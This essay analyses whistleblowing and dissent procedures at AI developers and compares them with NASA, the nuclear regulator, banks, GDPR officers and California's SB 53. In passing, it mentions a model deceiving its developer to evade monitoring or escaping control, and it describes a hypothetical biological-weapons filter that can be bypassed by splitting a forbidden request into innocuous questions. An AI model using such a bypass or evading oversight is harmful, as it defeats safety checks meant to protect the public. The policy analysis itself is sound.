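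AIWI particularly liked Anthropic's commitment in the December version to check that people follow the policy, using ongoing monitoring and internal and external reviews. Anthropic had already given some information about use of the channel to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. AIWI was less sure how far the policy covers outside research partners, or on what legal basis Anthropic describes an internal report as protected activity.

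### An evaluator who thinks the test was too weak

Suppose an evaluator is testing whether a model can carry out one difficult step of a cyberattack. The test plan gives the model 20 attempts, and it fails them all. She thinks it should have had 200. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is only 18% in 20 attempts but 87% in 200. A real attacker could easily make 200 attempts. The company's framework sets no minimum, so nobody has broken a rule. Her manager has listened to her and disagrees, and the launch is in two weeks.

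Her concern clearly qualifies at OpenAI, since gaps in testing are close to the company's own examples. She goes to Compliance, which asks an expert and looks at what the Safety Advisory Group received. If the group read only that the model had failed the test, it lacked a fact it needed, and Compliance has good reason to send the concern up. If the group read that the model had failed 20 attempts, and accepted that, Compliance can close the matter and would then tell her that the review had ended, though perhaps not why.

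This procedure is well suited to cases where findings lose their caveats on the way up to leaders, and it would have suited Challenger too. It would have done much less for the GPT-4o testers, because the decision-makers already knew they were uneasy, and nothing for Lochridge, because he had sent his report to the chief executive. Even for Challenger, the review would have had to finish overnight, and OpenAI has not set a deadline for these reviews or promised to delay a launch until one is finished.

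At Anthropic, an employee who objects to a weak test first has to work out whether it counts as noncompliance. Since February she has been able to ask informally. If the answer is no, the published procedure gives her no further steps, and she has to go back to persuading colleagues. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy also covers credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy. The published document deals with violations of a specific policy, so the broader coverage is presumably in one of the unpublished policies. She can probably read those, but outsiders cannot see who would receive her report or whether anyone would have to reply.

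### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google has no public policy of this kind for Google DeepMind. In its Code of Conduct, Google tells staff how to raise concerns and promises no retaliation, and it says several internal policies cover the rest. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Google DeepMind seems to have described a better procedure than either of its rivals has published. The company would acknowledge a report within 7 days, give an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90. If it missed a deadline, the reporter could escalate internally or go to a regulator. This procedure would help the evaluator considerably if it works as described, but nobody outside Google can check the wording.

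Meta keeps its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy internal and summarises it in its Code of Conduct. By mid-2026 it was also developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic risks. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and every report would ultimately go to an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. A report would be certain to reach someone senior, which is more than OpenAI promises, but the Chief AI Officer may well be the person who wants the launch.

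Microsoft is more open about its reporting system than the AI developers are. The Future of Life Institute names it among large companies that are open about such systems, and some of those companies publish yearly statistics on them.

xAI told the Institute in 2025 that it had a policy but had not made it public. The only concerns it listed as covered were violations of laws and regulations. On that answer the evaluator's complaint would fall outside the policy altogether, because no law says how many attempts a model must get.

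### Outsiders' scores

AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and legal experts. The campaign sorts companies into three levels. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than the existence of a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, and how many of the people who made them have since left. OpenAI reached Level 1 in October 2024 and Anthropic in December 2025. No AI company that AIWI tracks had reached Level 2.

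The campaign's case for Level 1 is hard to rebut. A reporting policy contains no trade secrets, and manufacturers and banks already publish theirs, including ASML, which makes the machines that chipmakers depend on. AIWI also cites a study of 70 companies in the Netherlands, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Publishing the policy also lets employees read it without having to ask anyone. One AI employee told AIWI, referring to the company's own procedures, that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, but he declined to name the company.

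AIWI also assessed the contents of OpenAI's policy. It had made 13 recommendations on the 2024 version and found that the 2026 version at least partly met 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received AIWI's findings. AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines. It still found no right of appeal, no direct route to the board's safety committee, no published measure of whether the system works, and no promise of the monthly updates that California law requires for reports made through the anonymous channel. It also warned that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court beyond what the law already provides.

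The Future of Life Institute rates each company's policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria in five groups, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. It gives 0 where it has no information. The overall score is the average of the five group scores.

| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
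| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| How the company investigates | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| **Overall, summer 2026** | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| **Overall, winter 2025** | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0 in 2026, and Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5.

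The order of the top three means very little. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 for letting anonymous reporters and investigators communicate securely, although OpenAI's policy describes exactly that for the Integrity Line, and the institute had given it 10 on the same criterion in 2025. Restoring the 10 would raise OpenAI's overall score to 5.6, level with Google. But OpenAI also got full marks for deadlines that cover only misconduct. For someone raising a safety concern, the two deadline criteria should arguably score 0. With both changes, OpenAI would get 4.8.

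Google's score nearly matches Anthropic's and beats OpenAI's, even though Google has not published its policy. The Institute counts survey answers as evidence, so a company can earn points for protections that only its own staff can read about. After Anthropic published its policy, its score for protecting responsible disclosure to the media fell from 10 to 0, and its score for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives fell from 7 to 0.

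The low scores are more informative than the ranking. Every company scored 0 on measuring whether its system works, having an outsider certify it, and monitoring for retaliation for a year after a case closes. OpenAI may check after 30 to 45 days, but this did not earn a point and would probably miss a good deal of retaliation, since a manager who resents an objector can wait for the next annual review.

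A company with good written rules can also behave badly. Meta's score more than doubled between the two editions, but the Institute thinks Meta's other behaviour undermines its policy. Meta has been enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

### Objections, and what the companies can reply

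The compliance team works for the company whose launch the objector wants to delay. OpenAI's 2024 policy was worse in this respect because it routed reports through the legal team, which would also defend the company if the reporter sued. AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that company lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower".

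OpenAI can reply that Compliance now coordinates the process and that staff who distrust it may go straight to a government agency. It also told the Institute that its whistleblowing staff can open investigations on their own authority, even into senior management, and can hire outside experts without approval. These are real safeguards for misconduct cases but weaker ones for safety concerns, which OpenAI does not formally investigate. OpenAI also told the Institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but its policy gives them no way to do so, and only Compliance is described as passing concerns to the board. Publishing an email address for the Safety and Security Committee would fix this with little effort.

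A second worry is that reporting internally is dangerous for whistleblowers. AIWI notes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported inside their company. Whether this means internal reporting is riskier depends on how many whistleblowers start there. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 whistleblowers suffer retaliation, 95 of them after reporting internally. If 950 of the 1,000 reported internally first, their risk was 10%, the same as for those who went straight outside. If only 750 did, their risk was 12.7%, against 2% for the others. Reporting internally probably does add some risk, if only because an employer can't punish a report it doesn't know about.

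Companies address this by letting staff report anonymously, and OpenAI says it cannot trace who used its Integrity Line. Anonymity protects someone reporting a widely known problem, but it does little for the evaluator in the example, because perhaps three people know how many attempts the model had, and her manager remembers which of them complained.

Internal channels are hardest to defend when reviewers have simply lost an argument. OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it came from good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, and says that if it did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is true, and a company could not function if every overruled employee had a right to a second hearing. Compliance would also be a poor judge of whether 20 attempts are enough. But the most serious objections may well be disagreements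 of this kind. If the Safety Advisory Group has all the facts and misjudges them, Compliance will find that the right people decided on enough information, and the launch will go ahead.

The Institute proposes barring OpenAI's leadership from overruling the Safety Advisory Group. The companies can fairly reply that the group's members are leaders from across OpenAI, so the change would only let a different set of senior people make the final decision, and an evaluator they overruled would be no better off. She would gain more if whoever makes the decision had to tell her why 20 attempts were enough. An executive could explain that in a paragraph and still launch on time, so the companies' case for letting leaders decide is no reason to reject this requirement.

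## The case for independent reviewers and a formal right to dissent

People who favour independent review would give the evaluator a right to that written explanation and would also change whom she works for. In their view, a good channel doesn't help much if the executive who wants the launch also sets her team's budget and decides whether her manager gets promoted. Before she has anything to report, the product side may have given her four days of testing when she asked for ten. Advocates want safety reviewers to have a budget that the product side cannot cut and their own line of managers, leading to someone who is not responsible for the launch date.

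Formal dissent would also leave a record, because someone senior would have to sign the reasons for going ahead with the launch, and those reasons would still be on file if the model later did harm.

NASA, the US nuclear regulator, large banks and European companies that handle personal data all have some version of this.

### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done, so they wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit.

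The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later counted three separate requests for images, which went to different managers. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard on 22 January that someone was asking for images. She looked for someone with a requirement for them, found nobody, and ended the effort without asking the engineers who were assessing the damage. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead that group, drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", showed it to a colleague and never sent it. He told the Board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

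The Board found that the engineers had had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had before the Challenger launch. It also found that NASA's safety staff had attended the meetings but were passive, and that their funding depended on the programmes they were supposed to check. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and every waiver of them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

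NASA (2013) traces both its technical authority and its protection of dissent to the Board's report. The agency now has three such authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health. Each reports separately up to the Administrator, who heads NASA. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, an older guide, a programme must follow an authority's direction on the requirements that authority has set, although it can ask higher levels to review the direction. With a separate authority, the manager who needs the flight doesn't also grant the waiver. That would have mattered before Challenger, when Lawrence Mulloy was able to waive a launch constraint he had imposed himself.

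Independent funding took longer. In a decision memo fifteen years after the accident, NASA (2018) approved a plan to define a minimum core of independently funded technical authority and look for gaps in it.

At NASA, people who have argued against a decision and lost can file a Formal Dissent, which was called a "Dissenting Opinion" until 2020. NASA (2023) defines it as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges not to be in NASA's best interests, and important enough to need a timely decision by higher management. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ’s* adds that the person must specifically ask for the dissent to go on record. A worried remark in a meeting does not count, so under this rule the GPT-4o testers who felt that the model was slightly off would have had to decide whether to object formally.

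The dissenter and the person she disagrees with then write a single document together. It sets out the facts that both accept, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends. Both sides approve the text and send it to the next level of management, and they notify the level above that. If there is no time, they present the case together orally and write it up afterwards. The manager's decision goes to the dissenter and into the project's records. If she is still dissatisfied she can appeal upwards, as far as the Administrator. (The NASA (2021) edition of the spaceflight requirements carried an expiry date of 3 August 2026. The agency's governance handbook, revised in December 2023, also provides for Formal Dissent.)

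The joint document is probably the most useful part for an AI company. A manager cannot turn "we could not rule it out" into "no evidence" if the evaluator has to approve the wording. It is also fairer to the manager, because the evaluator has to state his reasons in a form the manager accepts. It would also have given Rocha somewhere to send his email without going over anyone's head, since the procedure is part of the chain of command.

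### The nuclear regulator's two procedures

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has one procedure for objecting to a draft document and another for objecting to a position the agency has already adopted.

Staff use non-concurrence while a document is still under review. Under the rules in NRC (2020), an employee who disagrees explains why on a form, and the manager who handles the objection must be senior to whoever will sign the document. The form stays with the document, and senior officials must read it before they sign the document or send it back. If the document goes to the commissioners who head the agency, the form goes too, even if the covering text does not mention it. Managers must not hold the objector accountable for any delay. They should adjust the schedule where possible, but the NRC also has a process for signing a document before the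 objection is closed.

The other procedure, the differing professional opinion, is more elaborate. NRC (2023) requires the employee to describe the position she disputes, the likely consequences if the agency keeps it, and the alternatives. She can suggest members for the review panel, which normally has three people, including one from her list. Neither her manager nor her manager's manager may chair it. The panel and the employee agree on a summary of the issues. The panel is not supposed to consider her qualifications or possible motives in its review. It then reports to a senior official, usually the head of the office that produced the disputed document. That official makes the decision and explains it in writing. The employee can appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

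When the case closes, the employee can ask the NRC to publish the file. Management decides how much to release, but the agency keeps the file for 30 years and normally tells its staff the outcome. An employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to submit the opinion for her. She can prepare it during working hours, and it must not count against her in her performance appraisal. She still has to carry out the final decision, even if she thinks it is wrong.

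The obvious weakness is that the head of the office often judges that office's own work and is not bound by the panel's report. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, adds in *NRC's Decision Making* that with at least three members on the panel, those sympathetic to the objector will not form a majority. In the case it describes, staff objected to the NRC's approval of requests from a plant owner. The panel reported on 5 June 2017, the director decided on 28 June, and the NRC published the documents on 21 July. An outsider could therefore read the objection, the panel's view and the director's reasons, which nobody can do for a disputed AI launch.

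The 2023 procedure was also slow. The NRC allowed 10 business days for screening, 10 to try for a quick settlement, 10 to appoint a panel, 75 for the panel's report and 30 for a decision, a total of 135 business days, or 27 weeks. An employee then had 15 business days to appeal, and the appeal could take another 77. An objection that used all this time would take about 45 weeks, which is longer than some AI models remain their company's flagship.

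The NRC shortened both procedures in March 2026. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the agency now aims to finish a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 business days, compared with 59 before, and a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21. Two trial cases took 7.5 days on average. Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else, and the NRC first checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue. Congress had asked that any delay be proportionate to the safety significance of the objection, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had recommended faster decisions. Mike King, the NRC's executive director, said that many of the disputes were "not all that safety significant".

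He may be right, but the new system depends on a screening tool that ranks each objection by its significance, which is often the very thing in dispute. If the evaluator thinks 20 attempts are dangerously few and her manager thinks the objection is minor, whoever ranks it partly decides the dispute. The NRC's figures are still useful to AI companies because they suggest that a serious review of a technical objection can take days.

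### Bank risk officers and "effective challenge"

Banks use mathematical models to price loans and estimate losses, and a flawed model can cost them a lot of money. In 2011 American supervisors told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed and objective people who could get the models changed. The supervisors thought effective challenge depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. The idea appeals for AI companies because an AI evaluator may well have the competence but lack the influence.

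However, the 2011 guidance is no longer current. Three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's version, among the documents they withdrew. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from one of the three agencies, does not use the phrase "effective challenge", though the new guidance still covers validation, governance and the roles of the people involved. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the new guidance, which excludes generative and agentic AI as too novel and fast-changing. The agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use such systems.

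The chief risk officer, the executive in charge of judging a bank's risks, has firmer backing. Federal Reserve rules require this officer at a large bank holding company to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. In 2015 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, recommended that the board approve any dismissal of the risk officer, that the bank disclose it publicly, and that the bank discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Under these principles, a chief executive can still overrule a risk officer but would find it hard to dismiss one quietly.

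An AI company could adopt most of this immediately. It would need a head of safety who has a standing place on the board committee's agenda and whom only that committee can remove. It would also need to keep the post filled. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022 and failed in March 2023.

### Data protection officers

European law already protects one kind of internal critic from dismissal. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that process sensitive data or monitor people on a large scale must appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the rules and checks that the organisation follows them. Article 38 sets out her position:

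- The organisation must involve her properly and in good time in all issues about personal data.
- It must give her the resources she needs and access to the data and the processing.
- It must not instruct her on how to carry out these tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for carrying them out.
- She reports directly to the highest level of management.
- Any other duties she has must not create a conflict of interest.

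The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a data protection officer may have a conflict of interest if they also decide why and how their organisation processes personal data. By the same reasoning, whoever chose an AI model's training methods should not review its safety.

The officer has no veto. European regulators recommend that she be able to put her dissent to top management, and that the organisation record its reasons for not following her advice. Article 38 does not stop an employer from dismissing her for an unrelated reason, such as poor work, and an employer acting in bad faith would presumably claim to have such a reason. Germany goes further and requires just cause for dismissing many of these officers, and the Court accepted in 2022 that member states may do this.

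A large AI developer with European users will usually have to appoint a data protection officer, who may be an employee. Under EU data protection law, the company cannot punish that officer for objecting to the misuse of email addresses, but the same law gives no comparable protection to an employee who tests whether the company's model can help make a pathogen.

### A dissent filed three days before a launch

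Suppose an AI company has borrowed from all four models. Its safety officer has her own budget and reports to the chief executive and the board's safety committee. Only the committee can dismiss her. A launch is set for 10:00 on Thursday. On Monday morning, the evaluator who wanted 200 attempts at the cyberattack step but got 20 files a formal dissent. The evaluator is two years out of university, and her manager disagrees with her.

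| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | Evaluator | File a page stating what she objects to, why, and what would change her mind |
| Monday 14:00 | Safety officer | Tell the chief executive and the committee chair, and appoint two reviewers from other teams, one of them from the evaluator's list |
| Monday 20:00 | Evaluator and manager | Agree a joint statement of the facts and of both positions |
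| Tuesday 18:00 | The two reviewers | Question both sides and give a written opinion |
| Wednesday 12:00 | Chief executive, or whoever is to approve the launch | Answer the dissent in writing, with reasons |
| Wednesday 17:00 | Evaluator | Accept the answer or appeal |
| Thursday 09:00 | Committee chair | Answer any appeal in writing |

The joint statement may already narrow the dispute. Both sides can agree that the model failed all 20 attempts, and that a model with a true success rate of 14% would do the same about 5% of the time. After 200 straight failures, the corresponding success rate would be 1.5%. Perhaps the manager believes that even 14% would be tolerable, because an attacker would still have to manage several harder steps. If so, the dispute is no longer really about the number of attempts, and the reviewers can concentrate on those other steps.

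They can also just run the test. If an attempt takes 40 minutes and the company can run 15 at once, the missing 180 attempts take eight hours. The results would be ready on Tuesday morning, and the dissent would have taken a night of computing and part of a few people's week. If the model fails every time, the evaluator will probably withdraw her dissent. If it succeeds four times, the chief executive has to postpone the launch or explain in writing why a success rate of about 2% is acceptable. He might have a good explanation, for example that only 40 vetted customers will get the model in the first month, and he can still launch on Thursday once he has given it.

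The committee should receive the dissent, the joint statement, the reviewers' opinion and the answer together, in full, before the launch. The safety officer could add a summary but not send it in place of these documents. Every quarter the committee should also get a list of all dissents, including those that executives accepted, showing what happened to each launch and to each objector's job. After a year or two, the directors would know how often the company overrules its reviewers.

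Three days would not be enough for every objection. A tester with a vague sense that something is off has no quick experiment to run, and a concern about long-term use may take months to check. Filing earlier would help, and both NASA and the NRC encourage people to speak up early, but an evaluator can't object to test results before she sees them. The company would therefore also have to set a minimum time between the last test results and the launch.

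Such a procedure may take little of executives' time. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and Nuclear News reports that NRC staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, though this could also mean that staff think the procedures are risky or pointless. An AI company would probably see more disputes per decision, since the science of testing models is much less settled than reactor engineering.

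### How AI companies have moved their safety teams

No large AI developer has publicly given its safety reviewers the standing that a bank gives its risk officer. Several safety teams have not lasted long.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team that month and said it was integrating the researchers more deeply into its wider research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never delivered the promised share.

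In October 2024 OpenAI also dissolved a team that advised on how ready the company and the world were for very capable AI, as the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team and described the change as routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. The disputed report about its preparedness team followed in July.

The Superalignment team mainly did research on future systems, and the other two dissolved teams did not test each model before release, so losing them was not the same as losing a check on launches. Losing the preparedness team would matter much more, if that report is right. The Superalignment team's experience is still good evidence about budgets. OpenAI had publicly announced the team's share of computing power, but when the power did not arrive, the team's leaders could do little except complain or leave. A safety budget is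 more secure if a board committee sets it and has to approve any cut.

In late August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that Google was moving its AI responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, as part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September. The move brings the team closer to Google's lobbying and public policy work. Some staff feared it would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions fears about the team's access.

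Moving the team from DeepMind to Google's global affairs department gives it the separation from model builders that supporters of independence ask for, but does not obviously make its oversight more neutral. Someone who reviews DeepMind's work from outside DeepMind has less to fear from its managers, and a company-wide department can look at products that DeepMind does not control. But a global affairs department has its own interest in what a safety review finds, since its job includes persuading governments that Google's products are safe. It would be awkward for the department to tell a legislator that a model is well tested and then hear from its own reviewers that it is not. By contrast, the reporting lines of NASA's technical authorities and a bank's risk officer end with the head of the organisation or its board.

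### Whether independent teams lose access and influence

OpenAI's reason for dispersing the Superalignment researchers is a serious argument against separate safety teams in general. An evaluator who sits with the people training a model can hear over lunch that the latest version is behaving oddly and look into it that afternoon. A reviewer in another department may get a finished model, a test plan and a deadline. Researchers also tend to be more guarded with someone they regard as an inspector. And the best people may not want a job judging models they never help to build.

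A NASA project's chief engineer works with the project every day but gets technical authority from the engineering organisation, not from the project manager. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes how a disagreement between the two goes up both reporting lines, with people at each level either settling it or passing it on. An AI company could likewise leave its evaluators inside the research teams and have the safety officer decide their pay and promotion. This would stop the launch team from punishing them, though it would not make them neutral, because they would still like their colleagues and want the project to succeed.

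For a small company, the NRC's panels may be easier to copy than a permanent department. The panel members have ordinary jobs elsewhere in the agency and are independent only of the dispute in front of them. Such people would be hard to find at an AI company where only a few dozen people understand a dangerous-capability test, because most of them will have worked on the model and nearly all will own shares in the company. The NRC lets its panels seek outside experts for highly specialised questions, and embedded evaluators could do the same job at an AI company if their contracts allowed it.

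Independent reviewers also need a right to information, or they will depend on the goodwill of the people they review. Article 38 is a good model because it requires both access and early involvement. An AI company could give its safety officer automatic access to every evaluation result, including those from abandoned and repeated tests, so that she would not have to know a result existed before asking for it.

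Influence is harder to write into a policy than the right to speak. The space shuttle Columbia's safety staff attended the meetings and were free to speak, but they did not press the engineers' case. A duty to answer dissents helps a little, because the chief executive has to address the argument even if he has never heard of the evaluator. But a safety officer whom executives regard as a nuisance will still learn less and persuade fewer people than one they trust, so some would-be objectors will decide they can do more good by staying close to the product team. That is a reasonable choice for one reviewer, but a company that relies on a reviewer's personal influence has no protection if a reorganisation moves that reviewer to another team the week before a launch. Requiring the board committee to approve any such transfer would take very little effort.

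## The case for legal protection when staff warn outsiders

A company can ignore the safeguards it writes for itself, read them narrowly or replace them, and the reviewer usually can't take the matter to court. For example, a board committee that can refuse to transfer a reviewer can also approve the transfer. People who favour legal protection are mainly concerned with launches where the company understood the objection and went ahead anyway, as OceanGate did after David Lochridge's report.

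Supporters of legal protection also expect it to make internal channels work better. Executives who know that an evaluator can lawfully write to the state attorney general have a reason to answer her promptly, even if she never threatens to write. If she has no such option, the company can keep her waiting without consequence.

### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) on 4 June 2024. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to share what they know. They wrote that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and all four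 who were still there signed anonymously.

They asked the companies to commit to four things:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by blocking vested financial benefits.
- It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
- It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
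- It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last demand is the most contentious, but it is narrower than it sounds. The signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to take their concerns to the public.

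Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, explains how trade secrets differ from confidential information, a distinction behind the letter. Trade secrets are details that would help another organisation copy a system. Confidential information is anything about the company that is not public, including internal discussions and safety measures that give it no competitive advantage. An evaluator who reveals that a model had only 20 attempts at a dangerous task discloses confidential information, but no rival could use it to build a model.

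The letter also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried the signatories involved no lawbreaking. A company could release a model that its own evaluators thought dangerous, and an employee who told the government would have had no offence to report. The signatories asked companies for promises, but lawmakers also took up the problem. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, says the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork helped persuade lawmakers that existing law had gaps.

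### California's SB 53

California was the first to legislate, with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. The act applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are large frontier developers and have extra duties. In January 2026, the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly identifiable frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. More companies presumably qualify by now.

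SB 53 works partly through an older law, Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or to a superior. SB 53 made many more AI safety failures illegal. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. An employee who reasonably believes that the company skipped a test its framework requires can now report that as a breach of the law. The same may be true if the company publishes "no evidence that the model can do this" when its evaluators had said only that they could not rule it out.

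SB 53 also added a section, 1107.1, for dangers that break no law. FindLaw publishes the text, which is fairly short.

The employees who can report, called covered employees, are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the definitions FindLaw publishes. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law and AI thinks the definition of a covered employee probably includes most staff whose work relates to safety. But a court could limit it to the safety team or extend it to everyone with some responsibility for information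 security.

**What they can report.** The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that what the company is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do this in one of three ways:

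- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

A covered employee can report the problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. The section does not mention the press, and the Institute doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

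These definitions exclude many risks. Suppose that one model has a 2% chance of helping with a biological attack that kills 1,000 people, which is an expected 20 deaths. Another will almost certainly contribute to 200 deaths in a year, each of a different user in a different conversation. Only the first risk could count, because the 200 deaths would not come from a single incident. The definitions may also exclude the concern of the evaluator who wanted 200 attempts at a step in a cyberattack. Her concern may qualify if she fears that the model could run the attack by itself, but not if she fears that a criminal will direct it, however much damage the criminal could do.

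Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees who believe in good faith that they have seen such a danger or a breach of SB 53. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. Directors will therefore eventually hear about an objection, but one raised in early January may not reach them until late March, when the model could have been on sale for ten weeks.

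An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but she needs "reasonable cause" to have a retaliation claim. If she makes a sincere but poorly supported report and the company works out who she is, section 1107.1 may not protect her. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her.

### One worry, three people

Suppose a company in San Francisco is about to launch a model with a filter meant to block help with biological weapons. The filter fails if the user splits a forbidden request into several harmless-looking questions. Three people discover this independently: a risk evaluator, a product engineer fixing a fault in the chat window, and a contractor hired for three months to attack the filter. Each tells a manager, who thinks the launch can go ahead. Each then writes to the attorney general and loses their job.

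The evaluator has the best claim because assessing such risks is her job, and biological weapons are among those listed. She still has to show that she had reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties, but that should be manageable for a pathogen. The company might argue that she was doing her job, not blowing the whistle. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a guide for employers, notes that section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking even when reporting is part of someone's duties. Section 1107.1 has no such wording, but a court would probably still reject the company's argument because the section covers only people whose work is managing risk.

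The engineer probably isn't a covered employee unless his duties include maintaining the filter, so he needs to point to a broken law. If the company promised in its framework to test against split requests and nobody ran the tests, or if it called the filter reliable in its published report, section 1102.5 should protect him. If the company promised nothing and described the filter accurately, he could be right about the danger and still have no protection. His safest course would be to give his evidence to the evaluator and let her write the letter.

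The contractor has no protection under either section, because both cover only employees. A court might treat a contractor as an employee after years of full-time work for one company, but three months is unlikely to be enough. The Institute points out that frontier companies often use contractors for this kind of work.

The rationale for limiting the law to people who handle risk is that they can best judge a danger and will send the government better-informed reports. This makes sense for subtle questions, such as how many attempts a test needs, but much less sense for a filter that anyone in the attorney general's office could break in ten minutes by following the engineer's instructions.

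The evaluator may keep her job and still fail to delay the launch. The Institute finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Lochridge did reach a regulator, but that did not help him much either.

### Proving that the report led to the dismissal

A dismissed employee who sues under SB 53 must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her protected report was a contributing factor in the dismissal, though not necessarily the main one. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

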